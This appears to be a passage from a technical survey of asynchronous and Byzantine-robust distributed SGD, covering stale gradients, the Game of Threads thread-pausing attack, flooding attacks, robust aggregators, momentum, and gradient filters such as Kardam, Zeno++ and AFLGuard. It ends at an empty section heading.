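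The upper and lower bounds are compatible because they apply to different step sizes. The lower bound applies when the server fixes the step size η and the scheduler then picks a delay long enough to exploit it, while the upper bound applies when the server knows τ_max and chooses η accordingly.

A guarantee that the model will come close to the minimum once is weak, because an old gradient can push it away again. Alistarh and colleagues therefore add a second algorithm that trains in stages and halves the step size after each. A thread may apply a gradient only during the stage in which it computed that gradient, so a large step from an early stage can't disturb a later stage.

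### What the proofs let the scheduler see

Most of the convergence theorems for late gradients assume a scheduler that knows much less.

| Theorem | What may influence the delays | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic consistency, Nadiradze and colleagues | Nothing about the examples that workers drew | A gradient that is right on average for the copy behind it |
| Fixed step, Koloskova and colleagues | Anything unrelated to the examples | To treat examples as if workers drew them on arrival |
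| Fixed step, Mishchenko and colleagues | No such condition listed | To count each gradient in full from the moment a worker starts on it |
| Delay-dependent step, Mishchenko and colleagues | Anything unrelated to the examples | Step sizes unrelated to the gradients they multiply |
| Batches of current gradients, Attia and colleagues | Nothing that happens in training; the delays are fixed beforehand | Accepted gradients that are as good on average as discarded ones |
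| Discarding above a threshold, Maranjyan and colleagues | Anything unrelated to the examples | Accepted gradients that are as good on average as discarded ones |
| Shared memory, Alistarh and colleagues | Everything, including every random draw | A small step size and a strongly convex loss |

Most of these proofs assume sample-arrival independence, meaning that a gradient's arrival time doesn't depend on the data sample used to compute it. They need this assumption because a gradient is guaranteed to be correct on average only when a worker starts computing it, but the server acts when the gradient arrives.

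Suppose that half the examples have the gradient x − 1 and the other half x + 1, so that the true gradient is x and the minimum is at 0. A scheduler that sees the examples delivers the first kind promptly and delays the second kind long enough that the server gives it only a quarter of the normal step. The model settles where (x − 1) + (x + 1)/4 = 0, at x = 0.6. The squared true gradient there is 0.36 however small η is, so the delays create an error floor even though every gradient is honest. If the server gave both kinds the full step, the model would settle around 0. Smaller steps for late gradients protect training from slow machines, but they also let an adaptive scheduler control how much each kind of example counts.

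Alistarh and colleagues number gradients by when a thread starts writing them, and by then the scheduler has seen them. If two threads are ready, the scheduler can let the more harmful gradient go first, so the gradient with the lower number is no longer right on average. Their proof takes the updates one at a time and needs each to be right on average given the past, so it seems to have a gap for a scheduler this strong.

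### From slowing to steering

The virtual model of Mishchenko and colleagues, which includes each gradient from the moment a worker starts computing it, can be used to bound how far a scheduler can steer training. With n workers, step size η and no gradient longer than G, the server's model stays within (n − 1)ηG of the virtual one, even if the scheduler sees every gradient before choosing which to release. The virtual model's steps are correct on average as long as workers draw their examples after reading the model. A smaller step size therefore reduces the scheduler's influence.

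With the same two kinds of example and 11 workers, the scheduler waits until ten workers hold gradients of the form x + 1, all of which push the model downwards. It lets the last worker train alone until the model is close to 0, then releases all ten gradients. The model moves to about −10η, which is −1 for a step size of η = 0.1 and −0.01 for η = 0.001. At the smaller step size, the shift is smaller than the model's ordinary random movement.

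If the ten gradients keep a step size of 0.1 from early in training after the step size for all other gradients has fallen to 0.001, the model jumps to about −1. Fresh gradients then need about 2,300 updates to bring it back to −0.1. If training ends before that, the remaining error stays in the final model.

On a bowl-shaped loss, the effect of any such push is temporary. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and a push at the right moment could determine which one training reaches. The convergence theorems don't rule this out, because they guarantee only a small gradient, which all of these points have.

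An adversary can do more if it controls the order of the examples, because it can then hold back more than n − 1 of them at the same time. Suppose a pass through the data uses 50 examples with gradient x − 1 and then 50 with gradient x + 1, with no delays. Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, the model ends at about −0.99, although every example is used exactly once. With η = 0.001, it ends at about −0.002. A harmful order is thus far less effective when the steps are so small that one pass through the data barely moves the model.

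### An operating system as the scheduler

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard the slowdown that Alistarh and colleagues studied as a denial of service. In their own attack, *Game of Threads*, the operating system can only pause and resume threads, but this is enough to change the finished model.

They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images split equally among ten classes. The step size started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 after 150 passes through the data, then to 0.001 after 250. The attack came after 350 passes, when the network classified more than 90% of unseen images correctly.

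In the simplest version of the attack, the operating system pauses one thread early in training and resumes it at the end. Each thread in this software keeps its own step size, so the resumed thread takes steps 100 times larger than the others. One such step usually didn't ruin the network, but several could return it to the accuracy it had before training.

A second version steers the network towards a chosen class. Each thread computes its gradient on a small random batch of images, and some batches happen to contain far more images of one class than usual. With batches of 64, one or two of the roughly 156,000 batches in the first 200 passes should contain at least 30% images of a given class. The operating system can recognize such a batch from the thread's memory accesses if it knows which images share a label. It then pauses the thread and resumes it at the end, again with the old step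 size.

The table shows how often the damaged network predicted the chosen class, for three choices of class. An undamaged network predicts each class about 10% of the time.

| Batch size | Share of the chosen class in the batch | Paused threads | Predictions of the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11%, 17%, 17% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 33%, 26%, 37% |
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23%, 37%, 36% |

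The gradients in this second version aren't stale by the usual definition. The software draws a batch before reading the model, and the operating system pauses the thread in between. When the thread resumes, it reads the current model, so only its batch and step size are old. A server that checked staleness would find nothing wrong. The pause also breaks the condition that workers draw their examples after reading the model.

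A third version works without old step sizes. The operating system collects many threads whose batches are biased towards the same class, lets them all read the same finished model, and then releases their gradients one after another. Each step is small, but the steps point in similar directions. With batches of 32 images, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried between 100 and 1,000 threads when the bias was 20% or 30%, and found that the attack needed fewer threads to damage accuracy when the bias was stronger. The damage is consistent with the limit of (n − 1)ηG, which permits a large shift when n is large. Many stale gradients from ordinary batches, however, did not noticeably change the accuracy of a finished model.

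All three versions of the attack must be timed to the end of training, because the network recovers if honest updates continue. The attacker therefore terminates the threads it paused right after their last harmful update and lets the others finish normally.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues obtained the accuracy figures by loading a trained network and applying the harmful updates directly. They tested pausing threads and observing memory on a real enclave, but with a simplified program that calculated no gradients. They did not run the whole attack on one system.

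A simple remedy for the first two versions is to make all threads wait for each other at the end of every pass through the data. The staged algorithm of Alistarh and colleagues has a similar rule that no gradient may be applied after its stage ends. Another remedy is to keep the step size on the server, since pausing the server stops all training. Many systems already do this, but Chiron, which was built for training inside enclaves, leaves the step size with the workers to reduce the server's workload.

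Stopping the third version is harder. Restarting any thread that has missed more than a set number of updates can help if that limit is smaller than the number of paused threads, but the operator has to tune the limit carefully. Hiding which images a thread reads would require shuffling the whole dataset without revealing anything, which is very slow for large datasets. Defences against Byzantine workers assume that only some workers misbehave, but an operating system can pause all of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that no existing defence stops every version.

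### Why gradients 1,000 updates old can be harmless

A test in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) seems to point the other way. Ten workers trained ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, in synchronous rounds. Four of them were Byzantine and always sent gradients from 1,000 updates earlier, which is two passes through the data. The server used SafeguardSGD, a method that adds up each worker's gradients over time and excludes workers whose sums differ too much from the others'.

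SafeguardSGD reached 91.4% to 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7% for training on the six honest workers alone. On CIFAR-100, it reached 66.4% to 67.0%, compared with 68.0%. It excluded none of the four workers that sent old gradients, and averaged all ten workers' gradients. The test therefore shows that plain averaging tolerated the old gradients, but not whether SafeguardSGD can detect them.

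Other defences did much worse under the same attack, as these accuracies on CIFAR-10 show.

| Method | What the server uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | The average of all ten gradients, since it excluded nobody | 91.4% to 91.6% |
| Zeno | The average of the six gradients that score best on a small sample of data | 77.3% |
| Geometric median | The one gradient with the smallest total distance to the others | 74.4% |
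| Krum | The one gradient closest to its nearest neighbours | 61.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | The median of each entry separately | 29.4% |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of these losses to the methods discarding so much honest information. A single gradient is much noisier than an average of ten, and the one the server picks may be old. Zeno was even slightly more likely to choose each old gradient (63%) than each fresh one (58%). The coordinate-wise median also reached only 31.9% in a test with flipped labels that didn't harm SafeguardSGD, so staleness can't explain much of its poor result.

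One reason that averaging worked is that fresh gradients were in the majority. On f(x) = x²/2, a server that averages six fresh gradients and four old ones makes the update

x_(t+1) = x_t − η(0.6 · x_t + 0.4 · x_(t−1000))

For any η up to 1/0.6, the new x is at most 1 − 0.2η times as large as the largest of the previous 1,001 values. The model therefore converges however old the four gradients are. With six old gradients and four fresh ones, this argument fails, and the model can swing more and more widely.

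The Byzantine workers also made much less use of their control over timing. They delayed every gradient equally and did not select those from unusual batches, so the errors from individual batches still averaged out. The server applied its current step size to old and fresh gradients alike. The delays continued throughout training, whereas the operating system in *Game of Threads* held its harmful updates until the end, when no honest updates would follow to correct them.

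## Why are false gradients harder to handle when updates arrive one at a time?

Smaller steps reduce the error from late gradients but not the error from persistently false ones. If the true gradient has length 1 and 10% of the updates are its exact reverse, the server applies on average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the true gradient, a bias of length 0.2. The square of this bias adds 0.04 to the bound on training error, whether the step size η is 0.1 or 0.0001.

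Reversing the gradient is a weak attack because the bias shrinks along with the true gradient, so training only slows down. A constant false gradient leaves an error floor, and the attacker chooses its size. On f(x) = x²/2, if 90% of updates use the true gradient x and 10% use a false gradient of −1, the model settles around x = 0.11. If the hostile workers send −1,000 instead, it settles around 111.

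Bounded staleness doesn't protect against false gradients. A hostile worker has nothing to compute, so it can send a false gradient as soon as it receives a model, and that gradient arrives fresh. Remedies for staleness then favour the hostile worker, because a step size that shrinks with delay applies its gradient at full size, and a server that discards old gradients keeps it.

### Comparing gradients within a round

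All gradients in a synchronous round come from the same model, so the server can compare them and look for the odd ones out. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define what a good rule for this should achieve. Let δ be the share of Byzantine workers, ḡ the average of the honest gradients, and ρ² a bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest gradients. A rule is a robust aggregator if its output ĝ satisfies

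E‖ĝ − ḡ‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

for some constant c, as long as δ stays below a limit of at most one half. If nobody is hostile or all honest workers agree exactly, the rule must return the honest average. Otherwise its error may grow with the number of attackers and with the honest disagreement. Karimireddy and colleagues also state a lower bound: in the worst case, every rule has a squared error of at least δρ², and beyond δ = 1/2 the error has no limit.

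In an example with five workers, each gradient is a single number. The four honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0, and the fifth sends −100.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds all five and divides by five | −19.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value | 0.9 |
| Krum | Picks the gradient closest to its two nearest neighbours | 1.2 |
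| Centered clipping | Starts from the last round's result (say 0.8), shortens each gradient's difference from it to at most 0.5, and adds the average difference | 0.86 |

All three robust rules keep the damage small. But if the fifth worker sends 0.7, which looks ordinary, Krum picks that value because 0.6 and 0.9 are close to it.

The median and Krum can also fail when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of skewed noise with mean 1.5 and median 1.26. A server that uses the median underestimates this gradient by 0.24, no matter how many workers it has. They also trained on handwritten digits with half the images from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. With no attackers, rules based on the median reached only 75% accuracy, which is what a model gets by learning the two most common classes and ignoring the other eight. They warn that skewed or heavy-tailed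 gradients are typical of language tasks.

Centered clipping satisfies the definition for δ up to 0.1, but with c = 4,000. At δ = 0.1 this permits a squared error of 400ρ², which is too large to be a useful limit, but the theorem still shows how the error scales with δ and ρ.

Bucketing is one way to repair the older rules. The server averages the gradients in small random groups, then applies the median or Krum to those averages. This makes the noise less skewed, but one false gradient corrupts its whole group's average. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of size s can therefore multiply the hostile share by s. With 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, and groups of five, an unlucky shuffle can put a hostile worker in every group. The paper's alternative mixes each gradient with its nearest neighbours, and it estimated the average of the honest gradients more accurately in the paper's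 tests.

### Hiding in honest noise

Even a good aggregator leaves an error floor if it processes each round in isolation. Suppose a tenth of the training examples have gradient 1 and the rest have gradient 0. The true gradient is 0.1, and in each round about a tenth of the workers send a 1. Now suppose every example has gradient 0, but a tenth of the workers are hostile and send a 1 every time. The true gradient is 0, but the server receives practically the same set of numbers. Its estimate must therefore be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

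Karimireddy and colleagues prove more generally that any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds can end with a loss above the minimum by at least the order of δσ²/μ, no matter how many rounds it runs. Here μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. The result applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and nearly every other popular rule.

Two published attacks disguise false gradients as honest noise. In "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch et al., 2019), the hostile workers send roughly the honest average, with each entry shifted by less than the typical honest noise. In inner-product manipulation (Xie et al.), they send a modest vector that points against the honest average, so that the aggregate update reduces the loss more slowly or even increases it. In a single round, these gradients look like honest ones computed on unusual examples. Over many rounds, however,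 the attackers' shift keeps the same direction, while the direction of honest noise varies.

In *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Roberts and Smyth (2022) prove that training with rules such as Krum converges to a point with zero gradient, even if different workers turn hostile in each round. This result is compatible with the error floor because the proof assumes that the aggregate always points sufficiently in the direction of the true gradient. Krum is known to guarantee this when there are more than 2q + 2 workers, q of them hostile, and the noise is small compared with the true gradient. With 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, the noise's standard deviation must stay below about 1/11 of the true gradient's length. Near a flat point, the true gradient shrinks but the noise usually doesn't, so this condition fails where the floor appears.

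### What momentum changes

In the example with zeros and ones, the server could tell the two cases apart by recording what each worker sends. Every worker sends a 1 now and then if all are honest, but if a tenth are hostile, that same tenth sends a 1 every time. To look honest over many rounds, a hostile worker would have to send a 1 only a tenth of the time, which would reduce the attackers' combined shift from 0.1 to 0.01.

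Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) use this idea in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, where the server averages each worker's gradients over the whole run so far and excludes workers whose averages lie too far from the rest. If the noise in honest gradients has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker adds a shift of 0.1 every round, then after 100 rounds the shifts add up to 10, about as much as the noise. After 10,000 rounds the shifts add up to 1,000, but the noise adds up to only about 100. SafeguardSGD, by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, extends the method to losses that aren't bowl-shaped.

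Karimireddy and colleagues let the workers do the averaging through momentum. Each honest worker i keeps a running average

m_i ← (1 − β) · g_i + β · m_i

and sends m_i instead of its latest gradient g_i. The server applies a robust aggregator to these averages. With β = 0.99, a worker averages over roughly its last 100 gradients, which reduces the variance of its noise to less than a hundredth. A persistent shift survives the averaging undiminished and has much less noise to hide in.

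In terms of the definition, momentum reduces ρ², the disagreement among honest workers, to an amount proportional to (1 − β)σ². Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lη, so the aggregator's permitted error, cδρ², is proportional to the step size η. So in synchronous training on shared data, an error that no step size could reduce without momentum now shrinks with η, as the error from late gradients does.

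Attackers still slow training down. The average squared gradient after T rounds is of order √((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ)). With n = 25 workers, 5 of them hostile (δ = 0.2), 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so training needs about six times as many rounds as it would with 25 honest workers. The bound of Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li has δ² in place of δ, so the sum is 0.08 and training needs only about twice as many rounds. They assume that no single gradient's noise ever exceeds a fixed length, while Karimireddy and colleagues limit only its variance, so an attacker's very large gradient can pass for rare but honest noise. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that the δ² term is unavoidable for bowl-shaped losses.

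Variance reduction works on the same principle. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, each worker corrects its momentum for how the model has moved since the older gradients were computed. The average squared gradient over T steps then falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2).

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them hostile (11 for the inner-product manipulation attack). Without momentum, every aggregator, including centered clipping, lost a good deal of accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Momentum improved nearly all of them, and with centered clipping the network came close to its accuracy without attackers.

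All these methods work only if the same workers stay hostile throughout. If the hostile set could change every round, records of past behaviour would not help, and the error floor would apply to every algorithm. A worker that can rejoin under a new name has the same advantage, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

### When honest workers have different data

The records also lose their value when workers hold different data. A worker that sends a 1 every time may be hostile, or it may be an honest hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's. Averaging over time removes the noise but not this difference. The proof in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) has lasting noise terms with the factor 1 − β, but also a term of order cδζ² without it. Here ζ measures how much the workers' true gradients differ. No choice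 of momentum or step size removes the cδζ² part of the error floor.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that different data also lower the share of attackers that any algorithm can survive. They argue that a fixed limit ζ on the differences is unrealistic. In a simple regression with one data point per worker, one worker's gradient can be x and the other's 0, and the gap grows without end as x grows. They therefore let the differences grow with the overall gradient:

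average over honest workers of ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² + κ² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

where f_i is worker i's own loss and f the average of the honest losses. (The paper uses the letters G and B for ζ and κ.) No algorithm can then give a useful guarantee unless δ is below 1/(2 + κ²). For κ = 0 this is the familiar one half. The two regression workers have κ = 1, which lowers it to one third, and κ = 2 lowers it to one sixth.

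Below that limit, the worst-case loss still exceeds the minimum by at least

(1/(8μ)) · δζ² / (1 − (2 + κ²)δ)

With μ = ζ = κ = 1, this is 0.018 for δ = 0.1, 0.375 for δ = 0.3 and about 4 for δ = 0.33.

The proof again constructs two situations that look identical to the server. For example, three of ten workers might pull the model strongly towards some point z, three strongly towards 0, and four weakly towards 0. Either group of three could be the hostile one. The right answer is 0 if the hostile group is pulling towards z, and near z if it is pulling towards 0. The other four workers are honest in both situations, but they pull too weakly to determine which answer is right, so an honest majority may not be enough. The constant κ limits how unequal the pulls can be, and ζ limits how far z can lie from 0.

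These are worst cases, and training can go better on particular datasets. Allouah and colleagues ran a small regression with three attackers and seven honest workers, who held one data point each. A robust method still trained successfully under four standard attacks.

### Nothing to compare with

Synchronous defences need all the gradients together, but an asynchronous server has to decide what to do with each gradient as it arrives. The median of a single gradient is that same gradient, and Krum can't score a gradient without others to compare it with. Otsuka and colleagues note that asynchronous SGD has no averaging step that a robust aggregator could replace.

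The server can create something to compare with by keeping each worker's latest gradient, or by waiting until it has collected several. But these gradients come from different models, so honest workers now disagree for two reasons. If two honest gradients come from models τ updates apart, and no update is longer than ηG, then

ρ² ≤ 2σ² + (L · η · τ · G)²

The second part shrinks with the step size, so it would do little lasting harm if all workers were honest. But attackers can influence it. They increase τ by sending more updates, and if the server doesn't limit the length of their updates, a single false one can move the model any distance and make the honest gradients disagree as much as the attacker likes. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) notes that delays make the disruption caused by Byzantine workers harder to detect, because a gradient that differs from the others may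 be false, or it may be honest but old.

Momentum causes a further difficulty because it averages in old gradients. In a synchronous run, an average of a worker's last 100 gradients covers 100 updates. If a worker in an asynchronous run delivers only every 70th update, the same average covers about 7,000. The average has little noise, but it reflects a model that is long out of date. Otsuka and colleagues point out that combining momentum with stale gradients is difficult even when every worker is honest.

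Dahan and Levy report that every earlier defence for asynchronous training, including those that give the server a trusted dataset, left an error that more honest data and updates did not remove. Their method, which keeps and weights the workers' latest momentum-like averages, removes this error. Their proof covers only convex losses, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

### Counting workers or counting updates

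Synchronous theory is stated in terms of the number of hostile workers, but that number can badly understate their influence on an asynchronous server, because faster workers send more updates. If 5 of 25 workers are hostile and ten times as fast as the others, they send 50 gradients in the time the 20 honest workers take to send one each. A fifth of the workers then produces 50/70, or 71%, of the updates.

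Such flooding takes attackers little effort. An honest worker has to compute each gradient before sending it, so its speed depends on its hardware, while a worker that makes up its gradients is limited only by its connection.

In this example, flooding raises the staleness of honest gradients from 24, the value at equal speeds, to 69, and lowers that of hostile gradients to about 6. A delay-dependent step size gives the attackers even more influence. Under the rule of Mishchenko and colleagues, when noise doesn't limit the step size, honest gradients get less than a fifth of the step that hostile ones get, so the attackers account for 93% of the total step size instead of 71%.

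Dahan and Levy therefore replace δ, the share of workers that are Byzantine, with λ, the share of updates that come from those workers. They argue that δ is a poor measure once workers contribute unequally. If 15 of 25 workers are Byzantine but the 10 honest ones are ten times as fast, only 13% of the updates come from Byzantine workers, and training may well succeed even though they are the majority. When all workers are equally fast, λ equals δ and the usual theory applies.

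Their definition of a robust aggregator therefore gives each worker's vector a weight, which in their method is the number of updates the worker has sent, and requires the output to stay close to the weighted average of the honest vectors. For a weighted version of the median, they bound the squared error by (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))² times the weighted honest variance. This factor is 1.8 at λ = 0.2, 30 at λ = 0.45 and 650 at λ = 0.49.

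The guarantee requires λ to stay below one half, and Dahan and Levy assume it does at every moment of the run. Even a short burst of hostile updates near the start would violate this assumption.

Otsuka and colleagues object that such an assumption avoids the main problem. The plain asynchronous rule does not keep λ below one half, and an attacker can raise it at will. In the example with 5 hostile workers out of 25, λ reaches one half if the hostile workers are only four times as fast as the others. Otsuka and colleagues make the same objection to theories that assume a known maximum delay for most workers, because flooding also lengthens the delays.

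The objection also applies to how researchers test their defences. In Dahan and Levy's simulation protocol, which Otsuka and colleagues reuse for the standard attacks, a third of the updates are hostile, so the assumption always holds. To test flooding, Otsuka and colleagues let 5 of 25 clients send at up to 30 times their normal rate. Doubling the rate raised the hostile share from one third to one half, and the maximum rate raised it to 94%.

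A server can't tell which workers are hostile, but it can count how many updates each worker sends. It could therefore enforce a limit on every worker instead of assuming one on the attackers. A server that uses momentum would still need such a limit. In Otsuka and colleagues' analysis of their own method, the extra updates from hostile workers add an error that remains even when the honest gradients contain no noise.

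## Can the server test each gradient as it arrives?

A server that receives one gradient at a time can still compare it with earlier gradients from the same worker, or with a gradient that the server computes on its own data. Researchers have built filters of both kinds. Either kind can reject honest gradients for being old or noisy, so the designer has to decide how many of these rejections to accept.

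### Comparing gradients with earlier ones

Kardam, by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, relies on smoothness. Each worker has a coefficient that serves as an estimate of the constant L,

K = ‖g_new − g_old‖ / ‖x_new − x_old‖

calculated from its two latest gradients and the copies of the model behind them. When a gradient g arrives, the server compares it with g_last, the gradient it applied in the previous update, and accepts g only if

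‖g − g_last‖ / ‖x_t − x_(t−1)‖ ≤ K̂

The server sets aside the q highest of the n workers' coefficients, where q is the number of Byzantine workers the operator wants to tolerate, and uses the highest remaining coefficient as the threshold K̂.

A second rule limits flooding by requiring that any 2q + 1 consecutive accepted gradients all come from different workers. With ten workers and q = 3, hostile workers can supply at most three of every seven updates. But at least one of every seven must come from the four slowest workers, which gives up much of the speed expected from asynchrony. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the rule is too harsh. Finally, the server multiplies each gradient by a factor that falls with its staleness τ, such as e^(−0.2τ), which is 0.09 for a gradient 12 updates old.

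The proof requires more than 3q + 1 workers, where q is the number of Byzantine workers, so fewer than a third may be Byzantine. It bounds the average squared gradient, but the bound includes a term (σ + LD)² that does not shrink with smaller steps or longer training. D is the radius of a region outside which the loss always decreases towards the centre. If the centre is a minimum, smoothness alone keeps the gradient inside this region below LD, so the bound guarantees little more than that the model stays in the region.

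In a test on CIFAR-100 with ten workers and q = 3, three workers sent −10 times their true gradient, and the server rejected every gradient they sent. When no workers were hostile, it still rejected 20% to 28% of gradients, which is consistent with a threshold that excludes three workers in ten.

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) reported much worse results for Kardam in a comparison with the paper's own filter. Kardam again rejected all the false gradients, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. Training on the server's small dataset alone worked better. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because four or eight of the ten workers were hostile and Kardam's guarantees cover at most a third. But Kardam also converged more slowly than the Zeno++ filter when no workers were hostile.

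The formula itself may be part of the problem. One update moves the model by only η times the length of g_last, while the noise in the two gradients doesn't shrink with η. With η = 0.01 and noise about as long as the gradients, the ratio on the left is above 100 even if L is 1. A worker's own two copies of the model are usually several updates apart, so its K has a larger denominator and is smaller. Applied as written, the test would reject most honest gradients. The 20% to 28% that Damaskinos and colleagues measured suggests that their software computed both ratios the same way.

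A hostile worker can also pass the test by sending the same false vector every time, which makes its K zero. Damaskinos and colleagues describe a related attack in which three of ten workers are hostile and keep their coefficients tiny. The server then rejects three honest workers instead, leaving only four useful ones.

They also prove that no method can withstand even one Byzantine worker if delays have no limit and the server accepts any number of gradients in a row from the same worker. In the proof, the server receives gradients only from the hostile worker for as long as that worker chooses. The proof assumes the server has no other source of information about the loss.

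### Testing against trusted data

Zeno++ gives the server such a source. The server holds a small clean dataset, its trusted data, and asks how much a gradient g would lower the loss f_s on those data:

f_s(x) − f_s(x − ηg) − a‖g‖²

The last term, with a small weight a, penalizes long steps. Calculating two losses for every arrival would be slow, so Xie and colleagues replace the difference by its slope. The server computes a trusted gradient v = ∇f_s(x), refreshes it only every k updates, rescales each incoming g to the length of v, and accepts it if

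η⟨v, g⟩ − a‖g‖² ≥ −ηs

where s is some slack. (The paper writes ρ for a and ε for s.) After the rescaling, only the angle between the two gradients matters. Dividing by η‖v‖² turns the test into

cos(angle between g and v) ≥ a/η − s/‖v‖²

In the experiments, η = 0.1, a = 0.002 and s = 0.1. When v has length 1, the server accepts any gradient whose cosine with v is at least −0.08, so a gradient can point slightly away from v and still pass. When v is shorter than about 0.31, this threshold falls below −1 and every gradient passes, including one pointing exactly opposite to v. The rescaling then limits the harm, because it makes every accepted gradient as short as v.

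The convergence theorem places no limit on the number of Byzantine workers or on how old their gradients are. It assumes that v is at most k updates old, that the squared lengths of v and of the true gradient never exceed V₁, that the squared length of v never falls below some V₂ > 0, and that trusted and true gradients differ by a bounded amount on average. For any loss, the average squared gradient then has a bound of the form

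Δ/(α√η · T) + (√η/α) · (a sum that includes V₁/2 and s)

provided that a is at least α√η · V₁/V₂. This looks as if smaller steps would remove the error. But no cosine exceeds 1, so a gradient can pass only if a is at most η(1 + s/V₂). Together, the two conditions force √η/α to be at least V₁/(V₂ + s), and the second term of the bound is then never below V₁/2. Since V₁ was the assumed ceiling on the squared gradient from the start, the theorem guarantees very little for any setting in which the server accepts something.

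The experiments are more encouraging. Xie and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four or eight of which multiplied their gradients by −10 before sending them. With four hostile workers, training with the server's test was slightly slower than ordinary asynchronous SGD without an attack. With eight, it was slower still, but it made progress, while undefended training and Kardam failed. The server rejected about half of the honest gradients.

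### Limiting direction and size together

AFLGuard, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, drops the rescaling and uses one condition for direction and length:

‖g − v‖ ≤ r · ‖v‖

Here r sets the tolerance (the paper calls it λ). If v were exactly the true gradient and r were below 1, this test would remove the error floor, however many workers were hostile. Every accepted gradient would be wrong by at most r‖∇f(x_t)‖, an error that shrinks as training approaches a flat point. Putting it into the central inequality gives

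average of ‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ / (ηT(1 − r²))

where T counts accepted updates. For r = 0.5, the bound is only a third larger than without any error.

Noise is a problem for this test, as it is for Krum. A gradient with noise of length σ passes only while the true gradient is longer than about σ/r, or 2σ for r = 0.5. Closer to a flat point, the true gradient is shorter than this, and the server rejects most honest gradients. Fang and colleagues tuned r to 1.5 or 1.8 for their experiments. At these values the server keeps more honest gradients, but it also accepts a gradient pointing exactly opposite to v, up to 0.5 or 0.8 times as long.

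Their theorem doesn't cover such values. It applies to strongly convex losses, workers with the same data, trusted data from the same source and a v recomputed for every update. Under these conditions, it guarantees that the distance to the best model shrinks by a constant factor with each update until it reaches a lasting error, but only if r is below 1. In the paper's linear regression example, r must be below one half when the steps are small. The theorem's constants contain √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m the number of trusted examples, although Fang and colleagues remark that the trusted dataset need not grow with d. In the regression, the guarantee needs thousands of trusted examples per parameter. The experiments used 100 trusted examples in total.

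The practical results are still good. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 when a fifth of the clients are hostile. The figures come from the AFLGuard paper (2022) and the tests in *SecureAFL* (2026), whose own method is in the last row. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

| Server | No attack, 2022 | Gradients times −10, 2022 | Attack tailored to AFLGuard, 2022 | No attack, 2026 | Adaptive attack, 2026 |
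|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26% | 90% | 90% | 22% | 86% |
| Kardam | 29% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 87% |
| Zeno++ | 41% | 60% | 82% | 23% | 32% |
| AFLGuard | 26% | 30% | 36% | 25% | 37% |
| SecureAFL | not tested | not tested | not tested | 23% | 35% |

Kardam fails here against an attack that it filtered out completely in its original test. AFLGuard does well in both papers, while Zeno++ does badly in the first and slightly better than AFLGuard in the second. In the 2022 backdoor test, the attacker's trigger worked on 1% of images under AFLGuard. But in 2026, against five newer or differently tuned backdoor attacks, triggers worked on 17% to 32% of images under AFLGuard and 37% to 54% under Zeno++. A plausible reason is that the trusted images contain no trigger, so v carries no information about how the model treats images that do.

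### An old gradient and a false one with the same score

Staleness causes problems for these tests even when the trusted gradient is exact and there is no noise. For example, the loss f(u, w) = (u² + 10w²)/2 has gradient (u, 10w), and the server uses a step size of 0.05. An honest worker receives the model (1.3, 0.04) and computes the gradient (1.3, 0.4). Before this gradient arrives, the server makes five updates with exact gradients. They bring the model to about (1.006, 0.001), where the gradient and v are both about (1.006, 0.013). A hostile worker receives the current model and immediately sends (1.0, −0.28), whose first entry is nearly correct and whose second is false.

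| | Honest, five updates old | False, fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1.3, 0.4) | (1.0, −0.28) |
| Cosine with v, which decides in Zeno++ | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ‖g − v‖ / ‖v‖, which decides in AFLGuard | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Zeno++ gives the honest and false gradients nearly the same score. AFLGuard rates the false gradient as better, so any tolerance that accepts the honest gradient also accepts the false one.

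With a step size of 0.005, the model would have moved much less in five updates, and the same stale gradient would have a cosine of 0.998. The server could then require a cosine of at least 0.99 and reject a false gradient at 0.96. In practice, noise rules out such a strict threshold. In a model with many parameters, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so if the two are equally long, even a fresh honest gradient has a cosine of only about 0.71. The attacker can send false gradients that stay within the margin the server allows for noise and staleness.

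### Sorting by staleness first

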